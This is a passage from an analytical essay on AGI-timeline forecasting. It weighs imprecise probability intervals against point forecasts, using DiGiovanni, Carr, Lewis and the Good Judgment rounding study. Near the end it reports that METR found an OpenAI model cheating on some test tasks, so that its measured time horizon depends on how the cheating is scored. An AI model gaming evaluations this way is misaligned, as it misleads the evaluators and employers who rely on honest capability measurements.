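No ordinary scoring rule makes the honest interval the only best report, so a reader who sees "10% to 40% that AGI exists by the end of 2035" has to judge the width by other means. The forecaster may privately hold a narrower opinion than he states, or he may sincerely give an interval that is wider or narrower than his evidence justifies. To check for either, the reader needs some idea of how wide the interval should be, and people who forecast AI disagree about that.

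### When no reason favours one number

Anthony DiGiovanni, the critic of best guesses discussed earlier, proposed a test in a forum discussion of the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*. He imagines a modeller who needs a median for some quantity and considers 40 and 50. If she can't give a reason to prefer one, or has reasons on both sides and can't tell which are stronger, he thinks she should keep the whole range from 40 to 50.

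He doesn't think every pair of numbers is like this. If he had to choose between 2030 and 2060 as the median year for AGI, he would reject 2060 because AI progress seems too fast. He trusts this intuition only because it draws on what he has read about timelines and on projections that seem conservative to him. A newcomer's feeling that 2060 is too far off wouldn't be enough.

He objects to precision in the central estimate. A forecaster could give a date interval a century wide and still be too precise for him if she was sure its median was 2041.

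DiGiovanni doubts that intuitions about AGI are accurate enough to fix such numbers, because forecasters get very little feedback on them and informed people keep disagreeing. He thinks an interval should widen gradually with how unprecedented the event is, among other things. In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), he adds that moderate imprecision about each of many variables can produce severe imprecision about a decision that depends on them all. The same happens to a forecast built from several steps. Suppose AGI by the end of 2035 requires three developments, and a forecaster gives each a probability of 60% to 80% if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all three then runs from 22% to 51%. With five developments it runs from 8% to 33%, so the upper bound is about four times the lower.

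One commenter replied that this was an argument against having probabilities for any unprecedented event, not just AI. The commenter said forecasters have done reasonably well at predicting increasingly unprecedented events, though AI may be the most unprecedented event anyone has tried to predict. The commenter also said that imprecise probabilities aren't probabilities, just as a range of numbers isn't a number, and noted that DiGiovanni was unwilling to state a median. DiGiovanni answered that his beliefs are still probabilistic, and that the forecasting record shows at most that people can forecast with some precision in some domains.

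One person who co-wrote the *AI 2027* timelines forecast replied differently. This co-author agreed that nobody can determine the model's inputs with high precision and expected much of the disagreement to last, but still thought the work valuable because it gives people a fairly comprehensive framework for thinking about timelines. The co-author also thought that using numbers made the reasoning more transparent than a forecast without them would. DiGiovanni welcomed the detail, but thought that if the forecasters' beliefs ought to be imprecise, an interval would be more transparent still, and that publishing precise distributions might mislead readers.

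DiGiovanni seems right about transparency. A modeller torn between 40 and 50 can run the model with both and publish both results, much as Davidson did with his low and high inputs, and readers can inspect the reasoning just as easily. His claim about unprecedented events needs qualifying, because a well-tested theory can cover a new case. As a commenter in another thread pointed out, scientists who know enough physics can work out what a giant high-speed projectile would do to a planet, even if they have never seen one hit. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI research leads to AGI, which is a better reason for a wide interval than novelty alone.

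### Two arbitrary numbers instead of one

DiGiovanni's test has a problem at the ends of the interval. If nothing in the evidence favours 12% over 13%, it is hard to see what could exclude 9% and admit 10%. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, raises this objection against philosophers who think that some evidence is too unclear to justify any exact belief. In one of her examples, which comes from Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence hardly supports a probability of exactly 44% that the next object will be toothpaste, but it doesn't support an interval of 20% to 80% over one of 20% to 80.001% either.

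A defender of intervals could say that the evidence permits several intervals, but Carr replies that it might then equally permit several exact probabilities, which would remove the case against exact beliefs. The defender could also say that only the vacuous interval is permissible unless someone knows the objective chances. Nearly all of people's uncertain beliefs would then have to be vacuous, because people almost never know those chances.

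Carr thinks the most natural answer is that the interval's edges are vague, so that probabilities near them would get less weight than those in the middle, according to how well each fits the evidence. She argues that this turns the interval back into an exact belief. The weights in effect give the forecaster's confidence that each probability is the rational one, and he can use them to average the probabilities. She would rather he held one exact probability and admitted that he didn't know whether it was the rational one. She doesn't claim to have ruled out every other answer. Her argument is against the claim that evidence can *require* intervals, so she can still accept that intervals describe real people's beliefs better.

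The best reply is that giving an interval leaves less to arbitrary choice than giving a point forecast. DiGiovanni concedes that the end points are arbitrary but says that imprecision can at least reduce the arbitrariness. Suppose the forecaster's interval is 10% to 40%, and he could as easily have said 12% or 38% as 15%. If he gives only a point, his arbitrary choice settles the company's decision whenever its threshold for preparing is between 10% and 40%, a range of 30 points. If he gives the interval, and each bound could be three points higher or lower, his arbitrary choices matter only for thresholds of 7% to 13% and 37% to 43%, a total of 12 points.

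The reply fails for narrow intervals. Someone who says "12% to 18%", with bounds that are just as rough, accepts 12 points of arbitrariness in her two bounds to avoid 6 points in choosing a single number, so she might as well say 15%.

A forecaster who can't choose between 12% and 38% will rarely know whether 12% deserves two or three times the weight of 38%. Equal weights would avoid that choice, but the average then depends on which quantity he weights equally. DiGiovanni gives the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 unit. Spreading belief evenly over the length of the side gives a 1/2 chance that it is under half a unit, while spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 1/4. The forecaster's average is 25% if he puts equal weights on all probabilities from 10% to 40%, 26% if he puts them on the corresponding yearly chances of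 AGI, and 23% if he puts them on the logarithm of the odds. These differences are small, but they grow quickly with the width of the interval, as the cosmologist's hundred orders of magnitude showed. None of the three averages is close to his own answer of 15%.

Walley, one of the statisticians who defined the bounds as prices, had already conceded part of the objection. According to Carr, he distinguished intervals that fully describe someone's indecision from intervals that partly reflect incomplete questioning, and he accepted that the first kind requires distinctions as fine as an exact probability does. A reader can sensibly treat most published bounds as the second kind. A forecaster who gives a bound of 10% then doesn't have to explain why they chose it rather than 9.9%, because 10% is where the questioning stopped.

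### A best guess and how far it might move

Gregory Lewis, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks a forecaster should give an unrounded best point forecast together with its resilience. For example, a forecaster might say 0.37 and add that another hour's thought would probably move this up or down by a factor of 2. Lewis compares the probability that a coin lands heads with the probability that it is before noon in a place the person has never heard of. A person might start at 50% for both, but an internet search would hardly change the first and would move the second close to 0% or 100% within seconds.

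A statement of resilience has to fit the point forecast. A forecaster at 15% who expects his forecast to rise on average should raise it now. If he thinks a month of study would take him to either 10% or 40%, he must give 40% a one-in-six chance for his possible future forecasts to average 15%. Likewise, someone at 0.37 who expects to halve or double that number should think halving twice as likely as doubling. Readers may assume that "up or down" means even odds, so it would help to state the chances.

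With those chances, the company can work out what the study is worth. If it waits now, it expects to lose 15 units. After the study, it would wait if the probability were 10% and prepare if it were 40%, so its expected loss would be 5/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 20, or 11.7 units. It should therefore pay up to 3.3 units for the study, provided its decision can wait a month.

| What a reader learns | "15%, and a month's study would take me to 10% or 40%" | "10% to 40%" |
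|---|---|---|
| Forecast to act on | 15% | None |
| Value of a month's study | Up to 3.3 units for the company | Unknown |
| Will more thought produce a single number? | He expects so | He may not expect so |
| Status of a colleague who believes 25% | Disagrees with him | More precise than he is, but compatible |
| Way to check the statement | Let him study for a month | Ask for the reasons behind each bound |

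The resilience statement is more useful if it is true. But DiGiovanni argues that imprecision is different from low resilience, because a person with imprecise beliefs need not expect to reach an exact probability by thinking longer. Someone might study AI for ten years and still have no reason to prefer 12% to 38%. If so, a resilience statement would misreport their beliefs, and the company would pay for a study that doesn't settle the question.

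Ordinary ranges often mix indecision with resilience. A commenter on Lewis's post prefers to give ranges because sometimes several numbers feel equally justified (indecision) and because there are often bounds that further work is unlikely to move the estimate past (resilience). A forecaster can avoid mixing them by separately stating the range, a single best estimate and how much further work would change the range, for example "10% to 40%, 15% if pressed, and I don't expect a month's work to narrow it".

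Lewis's main argument against intervals, in a passage DiGiovanni quotes, is that people who respond to pervasive uncertainty with precise estimates do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions. DiGiovanni objects that an imprecise forecast isn't a precise one chosen at random, so beating chance is no argument against it. But he accepts a more charitable version, that forecasters would lose information if they were much less precise, and researchers have tested a similar claim.

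### What rounding did to 888,328 forecasts

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, which ran a geopolitical forecasting tournament for a US intelligence research agency. The data contain 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made from 2011 to 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

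The numbers of bins match the language of US intelligence reports. Phrases such as "we judge" say little more than that something is likely, which amounts to two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, and official lists of terms from "remote" to "almost certain" make seven. The average increases in the Brier score were:

| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
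| Untrained, working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| All | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were so low before rounding. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding into two bins changes the 2% to 25% and the score to 0.0625, about 156 times as high. The superforecasters' median losses were much smaller, at 142%, 55% and 10%.

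Confident forecasts don't explain all the accuracy lost to rounding, though. For forecasts between 15% and 28%, rounding into seven bins worsened the superforecasters' scores by 16% on average and everyone's by 4%. But for the most extreme forecasts, rounding slightly improved the median score of the group as a whole, presumably because some people were overconfident.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which they could no longer detect a loss from rounding. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, which makes each bin about nine percentage points wide. This is a cautious estimate of how much precision was useful because, as Lewis points out, finer distinctions may carry some information even when the data are too few to show it.

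The study supports giving numbers instead of words. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, argues for the same practice using the example of a mission to Mars. "Unlikely" could describe either a 5% or a 25% chance of success, but many people would want to act differently in the two cases. An interval of 10% to 40% also excludes 5%, so the example is not an argument against intervals.

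The study also did not test intervals, because it only replaced one exact number with a less suitable one. A forecaster who publishes "10% to 40%, 15% if pressed" still gives an exact number. Accuracy is lost when the forecaster publishes only the interval and a reader uses its midpoint, 25%. If 15% is the right probability, that reader's expected Brier score rises from 0.1275 to 0.1375, or by about 8%. Asking for a single number as well as the bounds avoids this.

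### From 76 days to nine years

The tournament's participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, while the end of 2035 is more than 3,300 days away. Precision helped at both the shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but Friedman and colleagues warn that their data can't describe forecasts over several years.

AGI forecasters also lack the conditions under which the participants became precise. Brief training and teamwork increased the number of bins that participants could use. So did answering more questions, though the researchers couldn't separate the effect of practice from the statistical effect of having more data. Someone who forecasts AGI may answer the question many times without seeing an outcome.

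Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* describes when it would be reasonable to trust near-term forecasters about distant events. The forecasters would need to be well calibrated on near-term questions, and researchers would need to understand which habits of thought made them so and why those habits track near-term events. Researchers would also need reason to believe that the same kinds of processes drive the distant events. Similarly, people expect rain to keep making pavements wet both because it always has and because they know how it does so.

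The tournament is good evidence of near-term skill, but it provides little of the rest. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the AI questions in the later XPT tournament, which is a further reason for caution. Violet Hour is sceptical of most probability forecasts for AGI, especially when people quote them without a specific model, and compares making them to sitting at a poker table without knowing what a deck of cards is. A newcomer like that should learn the rules before calculating odds. The comparison seems too pessimistic for AI, because forecasters know a good deal about computing power, costs and the tasks that systems can already do. But they don't know which of these will limit progress, and they can't learn this from past scores on elections and missile tests.

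The rounding study therefore gives a good reason to demand narrow intervals, or single numbers, for AI questions that resolve within a few months, but it doesn't establish how wide an AGI interval should be. For longer horizons, DiGiovanni's view that the evidence leaves the right precision open is hard to dispute. Researchers could repeat the rounding test on AI questions that resolve after three months, one year and three years. If the useful number of bins fell from 11 to 5 as the horizon grew, forecasters would have some basis for widening their intervals further for 2035, but if it stayed at 11, wide intervals would look much less reasonable.

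### Checking a stated interval

A reader can also test the width by questioning the forecaster. He should already have given his reasons for rejecting probabilities outside the interval, such as 5% and 50%, and he should have no good reason to prefer one probability inside it to another. If 35% is inside, the reader can ask what he would think of a company that planned on 35%. If he says the company was making a mistake, he has a reason to reject 35%, and his upper bound is too high. Acting on 15% himself doesn't count against him, since he may just need a number. But if he gives 14% to 16% every time someone presses him, months apart and without remembering his earlier answers, his opinion is probably more settled than the interval suggests.

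The reader can also look at how the interval has changed, since even the passing of time should move it. In the committee whose members each assume a constant yearly chance of AGI, four years without AGI would lower the interval for the end of 2035 from 10% to 40% at the start of 2027 to 6% to 25% at the start of 2031. A forecaster who still said 10% to 40% in 2031 might have seen enough progress to make up for the lost years, but he should be able to say what that progress was. Good evidence can widen an interval as well as narrow it, but bounds that never move, whatever happens, are probably there to protect the forecaster.

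Sudden jumps suggest that an interval was too narrow. Suppose someone puts the probability of AGI by 2035 at 10% to 15% one year and 30% to 35% the next. To justify the change by Bayes' rule, she would need evidence three to four times as likely if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't. If she can't point to such evidence, her first interval was too narrow.

Forecasters sometimes widen their bounds for strategic reasons, so it helps to compare the widths they give for different questions. The committee's intervals grew wider as the date became more distant. A forecaster who gave 0% to 50% for 2030 and exactly 60% for 2045 would reverse this pattern. He would be vague about the forecast that readers can check soon and exact about one that few will remember when its date arrives. He could have an innocent reason, such as believing that everything depends on one unreleased system, but he would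 have to give it.

Finally, the reader should check whether the range mixes definitions. One example is the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the measure of task length suggested earlier for near-term questions, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it doesn't describe how long a model can run continuously. The research group METR (2026) found that the model cheated on some test tasks. The horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, which is its standard method, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The last figure is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks to give reliable measurements, and METR doesn't consider any of the three robust.

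Reporting "11 to 270 hours" would wrongly suggest great uncertainty about one property of the model, when most people could choose between the figures once they knew what they wanted to measure. An employer who needs the work done properly should count cheating as failure. A researcher who thinks the model might have managed some of those tasks without cheating has a reason to discard the cheating attempts instead. The choice matters for timelines because going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if horizons doubled every four months.

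Choosing a definition doesn't remove all the uncertainty, and can increase it. If METR counts cheating as failure, its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which is three doublings. If METR discards those attempts, the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, nearly ten doublings, because it then has no data for several informative long tasks. An honest report would give each estimate with its own range and counting method.

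The forecaster can examine his own interval for AGI in the same way. Suppose he gives 10% to 18% if AGI means that employers already use AI for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and 25% to 40% if it means only that AI could do those jobs. Preparing makes sense for the company above 20%, so his single range of 10% to 40% left its decision open. The company should wait under the first definition and prepare under the second, so it needs to work out which event would cause its loss.
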